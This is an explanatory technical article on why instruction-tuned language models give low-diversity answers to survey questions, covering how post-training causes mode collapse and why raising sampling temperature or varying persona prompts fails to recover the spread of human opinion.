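# Low Output Diversity in Instruction-Tuned Language Models: Why Temperature and Persona Prompts Fail to Recover the Spread of Human Opinion

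## How a language model answers a survey question, and how spread is measured

A large language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are instruction-tuned models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and give answers people like. Social scientists and market researchers now put survey questions to such models and use the replies in place of people's. One difficulty is low output diversity. A hundred people will disagree about whether the government should do more to narrow income differences, but a chat model asked the same question a hundred times will tend to give one answer, perhaps with a handful of exceptions. Researchers call this mode collapse, the mode being the most common answer.

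They usually either raise the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, or put a short description of a person (a persona prompt) before the question and change the person from call to call. Neither method recovers much of the spread in human answers. The reason lies in where the variation in a model's answers comes from.

### From a question to one drawn answer

A model handles text as tokens, units that may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. For whatever text it has so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The scores can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

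$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the sampling temperature, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. Under controlled conditions, the same text always produces the same scores, so only the draw is random.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

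| Temperature | Score 2.5 | Score 1.35 | Score 1.0 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The effect of temperature is easiest to see in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, where the sum in the denominator cancels and leaves $\exp((z_1 - z_2)/T)$. The difference $z_1 - z_2$ is called the logit gap and is measured in nats. The gap between the top two tokens here is 1.15 nats, so the first is about 3.2 times as likely as the second at T = 1 and about 1.8 times as likely at T = 2. No temperature changes their order. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software normally takes the top-scoring token every time.

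For a multiple-choice survey question, a researcher can sample many answers and count them, or read the probabilities directly. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard way to read them. The researcher lists the options as A, B, C and so on, ends the prompt with "Answer:", takes the probabilities of the letter tokens, and rescales them to sum to one. At T = 1, the two methods give the same distribution with enough samples, provided the model replies with only the letter.

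A chat model's first token often isn't its answer, because the model may open with a phrase such as "My answer is". In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of extracting a closed answer, from reading token probabilities to having the model sort its own free-text answer into one of the options. The choice of method significantly changed how well the answers agreed with human data. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, they read the probabilities after the working. By then the text has probably settled on an option, so measuring the variation between runs requires repeating the whole process many times.

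Option labels can also distort measurements of spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models on questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey and found that all of them favored whichever option was labeled A. A model that always chose A would give unanimous answers if the options stayed in a fixed order and evenly spread answers if they were shuffled on every call, with no opinion involved in either case. The real base models came close to this. Averaged over orderings, their answers were nearly uniform, even though one of the questions asks whether the respondent gave birth in the past year, and most people answer no. Varied answers therefore don't show that a model reproduces the spread of human opinion.

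### What post-training rewards

A base model is one that has only learned to predict text. Everything its developers do to it afterwards is post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, from either human feedback or checkable results, as post-training methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply instructions with example responses, and training raises the probability of each response given its instruction. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers that people have compared, and *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes its main variants. In one, a separate reward model learns to predict the human judgments, and the language model then maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Another, direct preference optimization, uses no reward model and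 raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the model's attempts and reward the correct ones. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers who work on checkable tasks often skip preference tuning.

All of these methods, in their usual form, score answers one at a time. They don't reward a model for varying its answers as much as a hundred people would, except to the extent that the example responses it is trained on disagree with one another. In practice, post-training tends to narrow the range of answers.

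### Silicon sampling

The idea of using a model as a panel of respondents owes most to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, which had gathered more than 1,300 citations by the count in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). Their starting problem was that a model's training text over-represents whoever writes on the internet. So they took their people from a proper survey, the American National Election Studies (ANES), a main source of data on US public opinion. For each respondent they wrote a first-person backstory from the recorded race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and so on, and had the model complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Each human had one simulated counterpart, and the researchers pooled the results. They named the method silicon sampling. If $V$ is the answer and $B$ the backstory,

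$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

The survey supplies $P(B)$, the mix of people. The model has to supply $P(V \mid B)$, the distribution of answers among people of a given kind, and the method is only as accurate as the model's estimate of that distribution.

The first results looked good. In the simulated sample, the Republican share of the two-party vote was 0.391 in 2012, compared with 0.404 reported by ANES respondents, and 0.432 in 2016, compared with 0.477. In a harder test, the model predicted one survey answer from eleven others, and the associations between pairs of items were about as strong as in the human data.

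Later accounts of this study tend to omit two details. The model was the original GPT-3, a base model, whereas much of the later work uses chat models. Also, in the vote test, the researchers read the model's probability of a Republican vote instead of sampling answers. To compare the model with individual respondents, they counted any probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote. This rule treats a persona at 51 percent the same as one at 99 percent, so the resulting agreement doesn't show that sampled answers would vary correctly among people of the same kind.

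The method of Argyle and colleagues depends on the software picking each completion by chance. They expected the pooled distribution of simulated answers to match the human one, given a large enough sample, but did not expect each simulated respondent to match its human counterpart. Suppose 70 in 100 people with a given profile favor some policy. A hundred calls with that profile should then return about 70 answers in favor and 30 against. If the model returns the likelier answer every time, the count is 100 to 0, and more calls won't help. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the need for individual records by drawing each trait separately from the group's overall figures, but it still used one call per persona and so relied on the same assumption.

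Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, trace the assumption that simulated answers are random draws to survey theory, which treats a person's answer as partly chance because it depends on which considerations come to mind. They reason that if simulated answers were draws, a persona should predict them about as well as the same attributes predict real people's answers. In their European data, it predicts the simulated answers far better. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, argue that no such draw takes place. When they ran each combination of persona and question 50 times with the chat model GPT-4o, more than half of the combinations gave the same answer every time.

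### Three failures that look alike

A simulated survey can have the wrong average, with the whole sample too favorable or too hostile. It can have the right average but too little spread, with nearly every answer close to that average. Or it can get the differences between groups wrong, for example by making simulated conservatives and liberals disagree more than real ones do. Critics and defenders of silicon sampling often misunderstand each other because they have different failures in mind.

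Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, scored averages, group differences and spread separately. They built a simulated counterpart for each of 1,271 participants in a Baltimore survey and registered GPT-4.1's answers to 22 new questions before any human had seen them. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect), though single averages could be far off, such as the one for how often residents go for walks. It predicted very well which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88). It predicted poorly how much people would disagree, with a correlation of 0.31 and an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the humans. Some of that shortfall may come from the low temperature of 0.3 that the researchers used. Still, someone who checked only the averages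 or the city–county gaps would have judged the simulation a success.

Group differences can also be too large. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the simulated samples. The variation in a pooled sample comes from disagreement among repeated answers from one persona (within-persona spread) and from differences between the average answers of different personas (between-persona spread). Too much between-persona spread can offset too little within-persona spread, so the pooled total may look about right even when every simulated conservative gives the same answer.

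### The measures, on one invented question

The example below uses a single Likert item, a statement rated on a five-point scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Its percentages are invented.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) | TV distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 3.0 | 1.60 | 2.27 | 0 |
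| Collapsed model | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Endpoint-and-midpoint model | 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 3.0 | 1.60 | 1.37 | 0.40 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The people's answers have a variance of 0.15 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.60, and the collapsed model's answers have a variance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, one sixteenth as much. A model's sample is under-dispersed if its variance is lower than that of the people's answers, and over-dispersed if it is higher.

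Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how evenly the answers are spread across the options. It is 0 when all answers are the same and, with five options, reaches its maximum of 2.32 bits when each option gets a fifth of the answers. The people's answers come close to that maximum, and the collapsed model's answers reach about a quarter of it.

The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap. For the collapsed model, it is half the sum of 0.15, 0.15, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.15, which is 0.60. This means 60 of every 100 simulated answers would have to move to another option for the model to match the people.

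A collapsed model, which gives the same answer for everyone in the same situation, can still match the human mean perfectly. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline designed to show this. The paper uses data from an unpublished experiment on Korean shoppers buying instant noodles under twelve promotions, and the baseline gives every shopper the human average for the promotion they face. For the number of packs bought, it has by construction no error in the mean and a perfect correlation across promotions, but all its shoppers facing the same promotion buy the same amount. The real models partly shared this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked changes in quantity across promotions better than any other model tested, but its distributions were more than twice as far from the human ones as those of a predictor that ignored the promotions and repeated the pooled human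 distribution.

Variance detects the collapsed model but not the model in the last row of the table, which never uses options 2 or 4 yet has exactly the human variance. Variance squares each answer's distance from the mean, so a few answers at the far ends raise it a lot. Lee and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* when they ran a six-item questionnaire on Llama 3.1 70B with no persona. The model put 60 percent of its answers on the midpoint and the rest on the endpoints. Its variance was comparable to that of the human panel, but its entropy was 1.24 bits, against 2.20 for the panel.

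Entropy ignores which options the answers fall on. It stays the same if the people's 30 percent on option 3 is swapped with the share on option 1, and it reaches its maximum when a model answers at random. TV distance avoids both problems but ignores the order of the scale, so an answer that should be a 4 counts as the same error whether it lands on 5 or on 1. Ahnert and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales, which is the average number of scale points the answers must move to match the people's distribution. In the invented example, it is 0.90 for the collapsed model and 0.40 for the endpoint-and-midpoint model.

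We should not expect a TV distance of zero, because random samples vary. A new random sample of 100 people from the population in the first row would differ from that population's true distribution by about 0.08 on average. The expected distance can be much higher when few people answer each item or there are many options. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), humans and models sorted passages into fine-grained categories. The combined models' labels were 0.49 from the human labels, only slightly more than the 0.45 between groups of the human annotators.

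## What the mathematics says about training, temperature and personas

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning, in their usual form, raise a model's average reward while penalizing it for moving away from the original model. This objective has an exact solution, which shows how varied a perfectly trained model's answers would be. Similar calculations show how much of the lost variety a higher temperature or a set of personas could restore.

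### The distribution that reward training aims at

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the starting model, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the model in training, and $R(y)$ its reward. The starting model is usually a base model after supervised fine-tuning. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training maximizes

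$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the solution in a few lines. Since $R(y)$ equals $\beta \ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

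The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, fixes that and takes a constant, $\beta \ln Z$, out of the sum. What remains is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so $J$ is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens at

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, which explains the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Direct preference optimization has the same optimum.

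To compare two answers $a$ and $b$, divide one probability by the other, which cancels $Z$, and take logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

For one-token answers, the left side is the logit gap after training, and the first term on the right is the gap before training. Training adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, to that gap.

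### Small reward gaps and ties

Suppose the starting model splits 60/40 between "agree" and "disagree", and "agree" earns 0.1 more reward. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal model splits 62/38, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it splits 80/20. At $\beta = 0.01$, about 3 answers in 100,000 would be "disagree". GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a common setting. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely, 0.1 more reward makes one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

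These numbers mean little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. When rewards come from human comparisons, the standard statistical model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, fixes the scale. It sets the difference in reward between two answers to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the first. With that substitution, the odds after training are

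$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The raters' odds then go up to the 10th or even the 100th power. If the starting model is evenly divided between two answers, the results are:

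| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51/49 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 98/2 | over 99.9999% for the majority |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 99.9999% for the majority | practically 100/0 |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty, even a 51/49 preference becomes 100/0. They also show that the optimum matches the raters when $\beta = 1$ and the starting model is evenly divided. If the starting model and the raters both split 60/40, $\beta = 1$ gives 69/31, because the formula multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds. Their argument already assumes a perfect reward model, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the problem.

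Raters compare two replies to a request, which is seldom a survey question such as whether the government should narrow income differences. A reward model trained on these comparisons then scores replies to questions that nobody rated. Its scores for "agree" and "disagree" probably depend more on incidental wording and tone than on how many people hold each opinion. But the two scores will rarely be exactly equal, and at $\beta = 0.01$ a difference of 0.05 makes one answer about 150 times as likely as the other, if the two were equally likely to begin with.

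Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, which leaves more variety than the table shows. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the distortion, but argue that it can't remove the distortion while the target itself is distorted. More training therefore makes the answers narrower even when every step works as intended.

The KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense that the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability, provided the starting model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof of this, which follows directly from the formula because $e^{R/\beta}$ is never zero. A nonzero probability is not enough for a simulated survey, because an answer with a probability of 0.0001 percent will almost certainly not appear in a sample of 1,000.

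Some researchers have instead tried the forward KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's answers and has a reputation for preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then $\beta\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda - R(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This version preserves more variety than the usual penalty at the same $\beta$, but the strength of the penalty matters more than which of the two is used. In the 60/40 example with a reward lead of 0.1, $\beta = 0.01$ gives about 96/4 with the forward penalty and 99.997/0.003 with the usual one. At $\beta = 0.001$, the forward penalty also reaches 99.6/0.4.

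When two answers earn the same reward, the second term of the log-ratio formula is zero, so training leaves their starting ratio unchanged for any value of $\beta$. Ties are common in mathematics and code, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. In theory, ties do not reduce variety. A model that started with a 60/40 split between two tied answers would keep that split, although an answer that started out rare would also stay rare.

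In practice, training can still collapse onto one answer when rewards are tied. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both numbers equally when correctly formatted. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. The formula doesn't fully explain this, since it predicts that a tie leaves the ratio between the two answers unchanged. The training process must have caused some of the collapse, probably because an answer produced more often also collects more reward.

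*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to maximizing average reward. According to the paper, the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that a rare good answer earns as much total reward as a common one.

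GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. They pick the most probable of the good answers as an anchor, and give every other good answer a bonus of $\beta$ times how far its log-probability falls below the anchor's under the starting model. In the formula, the bonus exactly cancels this shortfall, so all good answers become equally likely. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 in near-equal numbers. An even split suits random integers, but a model of a population that divides 70/30 should reproduce that split, and this method would aim for 50/50.

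### Raters prefer familiar text

So far the raters' judgments have been neutral between common and unusual ways of putting things. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they aren't. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and take text that is easy to process to be truer and better. If raters do the same, they will prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The researchers call this typicality bias and use a base model's log-probability as the measure of how typical a text is:

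$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They treat the base model as the starting model.) Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than 1, so training changes the split among equally good answers. It raises their base probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 5. The odds in a 60/40 split then rise from 1.5 to $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, which gives a split of about 88/12. Opinion questions are a natural example, since neither "agree" nor "disagree" is the better answer.

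To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each reply's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted a regression to predict which reply was rated more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

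A further check tested five base models on 2,500 pairs of replies from each of four preference datasets, counting the reply a model gave the higher probability as its choice. The models agreed with the recorded preference about 52 to 62 percent of the time, where chance is 50. One of the four datasets contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, so its results don't directly measure human taste.

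The evidence for some bias looks solid to me on these data, but the size of $\gamma$ is less certain, because $\alpha$ multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer in the formula and the average per token in the regression. For a reply of 100 tokens, 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, that makes $\gamma$ about 1.06, whereas plugging in 0.57 directly makes it 6.7. The two versions agree for a one-letter survey answer, but the raters scored full replies. Clarity could also explain part of the effect, since typical text tends to be clearer and a clear reply is more helpful. Matching the pairs on correctness doesn't match them on clarity.

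### What temperature can undo

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If training had only raised the base probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescaled them, sampling at $T = \gamma$ would reverse it exactly. For example, the invented population from the first section has 15, 20, 30, 20 and 15 percent on the five options. At $\gamma = 5$, these shares become roughly 2, 10, 75, 10 and 2 percent, and the variance falls from 1.60 to 0.39. Sampling the sharpened model at $T = 5$ restores the original shares.

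In practice, raising the temperature recovers little of the human spread. Part of the reason may be that commercial interfaces often cap $T$ at 2, which would leave a $\gamma$ of 5 mostly in place. But training need not stop at sharpening. If the true rewards differ too, the logit gap after training is $\gamma$ times the old gap plus the true reward difference divided by $\beta$. Dividing by $T = \gamma$ leaves

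$$\text{old gap} + \frac{\Delta R_{\text{true}}}{\alpha + \beta}$$

so the second term survives. Suppose the base model splits 60/40 for "agree", with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$ as before, and "disagree" earns 0.5 more true reward. The trained model splits about 5/95. At $T = 5$ it splits 36/64, and no higher temperature will take "agree" past 50 percent. The failure of temperature therefore suggests that post-training also changed which answers lead.

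Even perfectly reversing the effect of instruction tuning would only restore the base model's distribution, which may be as far from the distribution of human answers as the near-uniform answers to census questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

The reversal is also exact only for answers of one token. Slocum and colleagues distinguish temperature applied token by token, as sampling software does, from temperature applied to whole answers, which would reverse the sharpening. The two methods can even differ in which answer they make most likely. Suppose one answer is complete after its first token, which has a probability of 45 percent. Another begins with a token at 55 percent and needs a second token at 90 percent, with ten alternatives sharing the other 10 percent equally. At $T = 1$ the longer answer leads, by 49.5 percent to 45. At $T = 2$ the ten alternatives take a much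 larger share of the second token's probability, so the longer answer falls to about 26 percent, while the short one rises to about 47.

For one-token answers, temperature scaling never changes the order of the options by probability, because it "multiplies all score differences by the same factor" (*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, 2026). As $T$ grows, all options approach equal probability. Decoders that add separate bonuses for particular tokens can change the order.

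This matters most when people are polarized and the model favors the middle. Suppose 40 percent of people choose 1, 40 percent choose 5, and the other 20 percent choose 2, 3 or 4, while the model ranks 3 as most likely, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 5. Raising the temperature flattens the model's peak at 3 but never makes 1 and 5 more likely than the other options, so together they get at most 40 percent of the probability. Because 80 percent of people choose 1 or 5, the TV distance is at least 0.40 at any temperature.

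Even when the model ranks the options in the right order, raising the temperature may not recover the human split, because the gaps between options can be very large. Jang and colleagues measured gaps above 14 nats between the top two options on some test questions. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85 nats, and reducing a 14-nat gap to that size takes a temperature near 17. At $T = 2$ the gap is still 7 nats, and the model chooses the second option about once in 1,100 answers.

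Raising the temperature also makes the rest of the vocabulary more likely. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each score 20 nats below the top one. At $T = 1$, each is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, as likely as the top token, and together they take about 0.02 percent of the probability. At $T = 2$, each is $e^{-10}$ as likely, and together they take about 82 percent, so most draws would be stray tokens that don't answer the question. Real scores are less uniform than this, but the same effect can make output incoherent over a small range of temperatures.

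In the two examples combined, a temperature of about 16.5 would divide the top two options 70/30, but only around one draw in 21,000 would land on either of them.

A researcher who can read the scores can remove the stray tokens by keeping only the option letters and applying the temperature to those. This does not change the order of the options. The researcher must also choose a temperature, and has no basis for choosing one on a question without human data. Choosing $T$ so that the model's entropy or variance matches the human figure on other questions assumes that the model is too narrow by the same factor on every question.

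### What personas can add

Persona prompts work on another part of the spread. For a population divided into groups, the law of total variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid G]\big)$$

where $Y$ is a person's answer and $G$ is the group they belong to. The first term is the average disagreement among people of the same group, and the second is the spread of the groups' averages. In a simulated survey with one persona per group, these correspond to within-persona and between-persona spread.

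Suppose human answers to a Likert item have a standard deviation of 1.2, and so a variance of 1.44, and demographics explain 10 percent of that variance. Differences between groups then account for 0.144, and disagreement inside groups accounts for the other 1.296. If each persona always returns its group's exact mean, every group is right on average, but the variance of the whole sample is only 0.144, and the standard deviation falls from 1.2 to about 0.38. Adding more personas of the same kind doesn't change this, because the missing 90 percent of the variance comes from disagreement inside groups.

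Ten percent is a realistic figure for many judgments, though not all. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, ran regressions on ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The raters' recorded traits, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits, explained 0.5 to 10.6 percent of the variance in the ratings. Some of the remaining variance comes from differences between the texts, which don't arise with a single survey question. Excluding that variance raises the range to about 1 to 15 percent. The regressions were linear and ignored interactions between traits, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

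For the 2012 US presidential vote, the same method gave 72 percent. The variables included attitudes and behavior, and American votes follow such traits closely. If each persona returned its group's mean, the sample would keep 85 percent of the human standard deviation (the square root of 0.72), compared with 32 percent in the 10 percent case. The harm from within-persona collapse therefore depends heavily on the question and on how much the persona description reveals about the answer.

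A persona can't answer 3.2 on a five-point scale, so a collapsed persona always gives the same whole-number answer. If each persona picks the option nearest its group's mean and all the means lie between 2.6 and 3.4, every persona answers 3 and the spread between groups disappears. If half the groups average 3.4 and the other half 3.6, their personas answer 3 and 4, so a difference of 0.2 becomes a difference of 1.

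Vote totals can hide the loss of variation within groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 90 percent of one and 10 percent of the other vote Republican. If each persona always gives its group's more likely vote, the total is 50/50, which is correct. But if 60 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second support a policy, the same rule produces 100 percent support, when the true figure is 57.5 percent. A method can therefore do well on presidential votes and badly on a question that divides every group internally.

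A simulation can also reach the human total by the wrong route. If the personas have no internal spread, the differences between groups must supply all of the 1.44, which is ten times their real variance. The group means must then lie about 3.2 times as far apart as they do in reality ($\sqrt{10}$). With two equal groups, real averages of 2.6 and 3.4 would have to become 1.8 and 4.2. More generally, if the personas keep a fraction $w$ of the real within-group variance, the distances between groups have to grow by a factor of

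$$s = \sqrt{10 - 9w}$$

If personas keep half of the within-group variance, the factor must still be about 2.3. It falls to 1 only when one persona's repeated answers vary as much as the answers of real people of the same kind. Political views have an outsized effect in the simulated samples of *When Synthetic Users Fail*, which is an exaggeration of this kind.

Raising the temperature varies the answers within each persona, so the two remedies can in principle work together. The limits on temperature then apply to each persona separately. If the most likely answer for a moderate conservative persona is the wrong option, more randomness spreads answers around that option.

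### The objection from supervised fine-tuning

The mathematics about rewards does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse. Its loss is the average of $-\ln q(y)$ over the example responses, where $q(y)$ is the model's probability of response $y$. If the examples come from a distribution $p$, that average is the entropy of $p$ plus the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, and it is lowest when $q$ equals $p$.

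Suppose 70 of 100 example responses say "agree" and 30 say "disagree". A model that splits 70/30 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that says "agree" 99 percent of the time has an average loss of 1.39 nats, because its loss on each "disagree" example is 4.6 nats. Training on these examples therefore discourages collapse, whereas in reward training the same 70/30 division among raters would push a model with a small $\beta$ to near-unanimity.

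The KL divergence between the model and the population also limits how wrong the model's spread can be. One measure of spread is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ for a population split 70/30 between two answers and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer. The model's value can't differ from the population's by more than the square root of the KL divergence. A model close to the lowest possible loss therefore can't be much less varied than the population, and fine-tuning on enough examples from the target population should bring the spread to the right level.

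I think the argument is correct, and it rules out the claim that low diversity is inherent in language models. But it leaves several possible causes of collapse, including error from limited data. Suppose the true split is 50/50, and a model trained on a small sample lands on 70/30 half the time and 30/70 the other half. The average over training runs is exactly right, but each model is too concentrated. Skobelev and colleagues show that this kind of noise always adds concentration, while a systematic error in the model's probabilities can make it either too concentrated or too spread out.

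The researchers say the effects of preference training also persist, however much preference data a developer collects, because they come from the training objective. A chat model that has been through both stages carries the effects of both.

The training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the example responses. Developers don't normally draw those responses from a representative sample of the public, because they want a consistent assistant. If nine in ten example replies to opinion questions give the same careful, balanced answer, a model that gives that answer nine times in ten matches the examples exactly. This would explain why Jang and colleagues found that variety fell in an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, and at the supervised stage of OLMo-2's training.

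## Laboratory tests with a known target distribution and across training stages

The term mode collapse comes from image generators that kept producing the same few pictures. It caught on for language models after the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compared OpenAI's davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. The base model's replies to "are bugs real?" varied, while text-davinci-002 replied almost identically every time that the question has no one answer, often putting more than 99 percent probability on a single next token. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger preference for 97. When the prompt attributed the number to a fair die, text-davinci-002 preferred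 the highest number.

A low effective temperature doesn't explain all of this. Raising T to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before it had moved far from the stock reply. Janus also rewrote parts of the reply about bugs and had the model continue from there. Most continuations still ended with nearly the same sentence, that each person must decide whether bugs are real. The base model showed nothing similar, even at low temperatures.

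The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Janus then learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction. OpenAI had published only that the model used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. The model was also probably built on code-davinci-002, a relative of davinci, rather than on davinci itself, although code-davinci-002's random numbers looked much like davinci's. The observations stand, but they don't show which kind of training caused the collapse. RLHF can cause something similar. According to an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, a model trained too hard to write positive text turned every story into a description of a wedding party.

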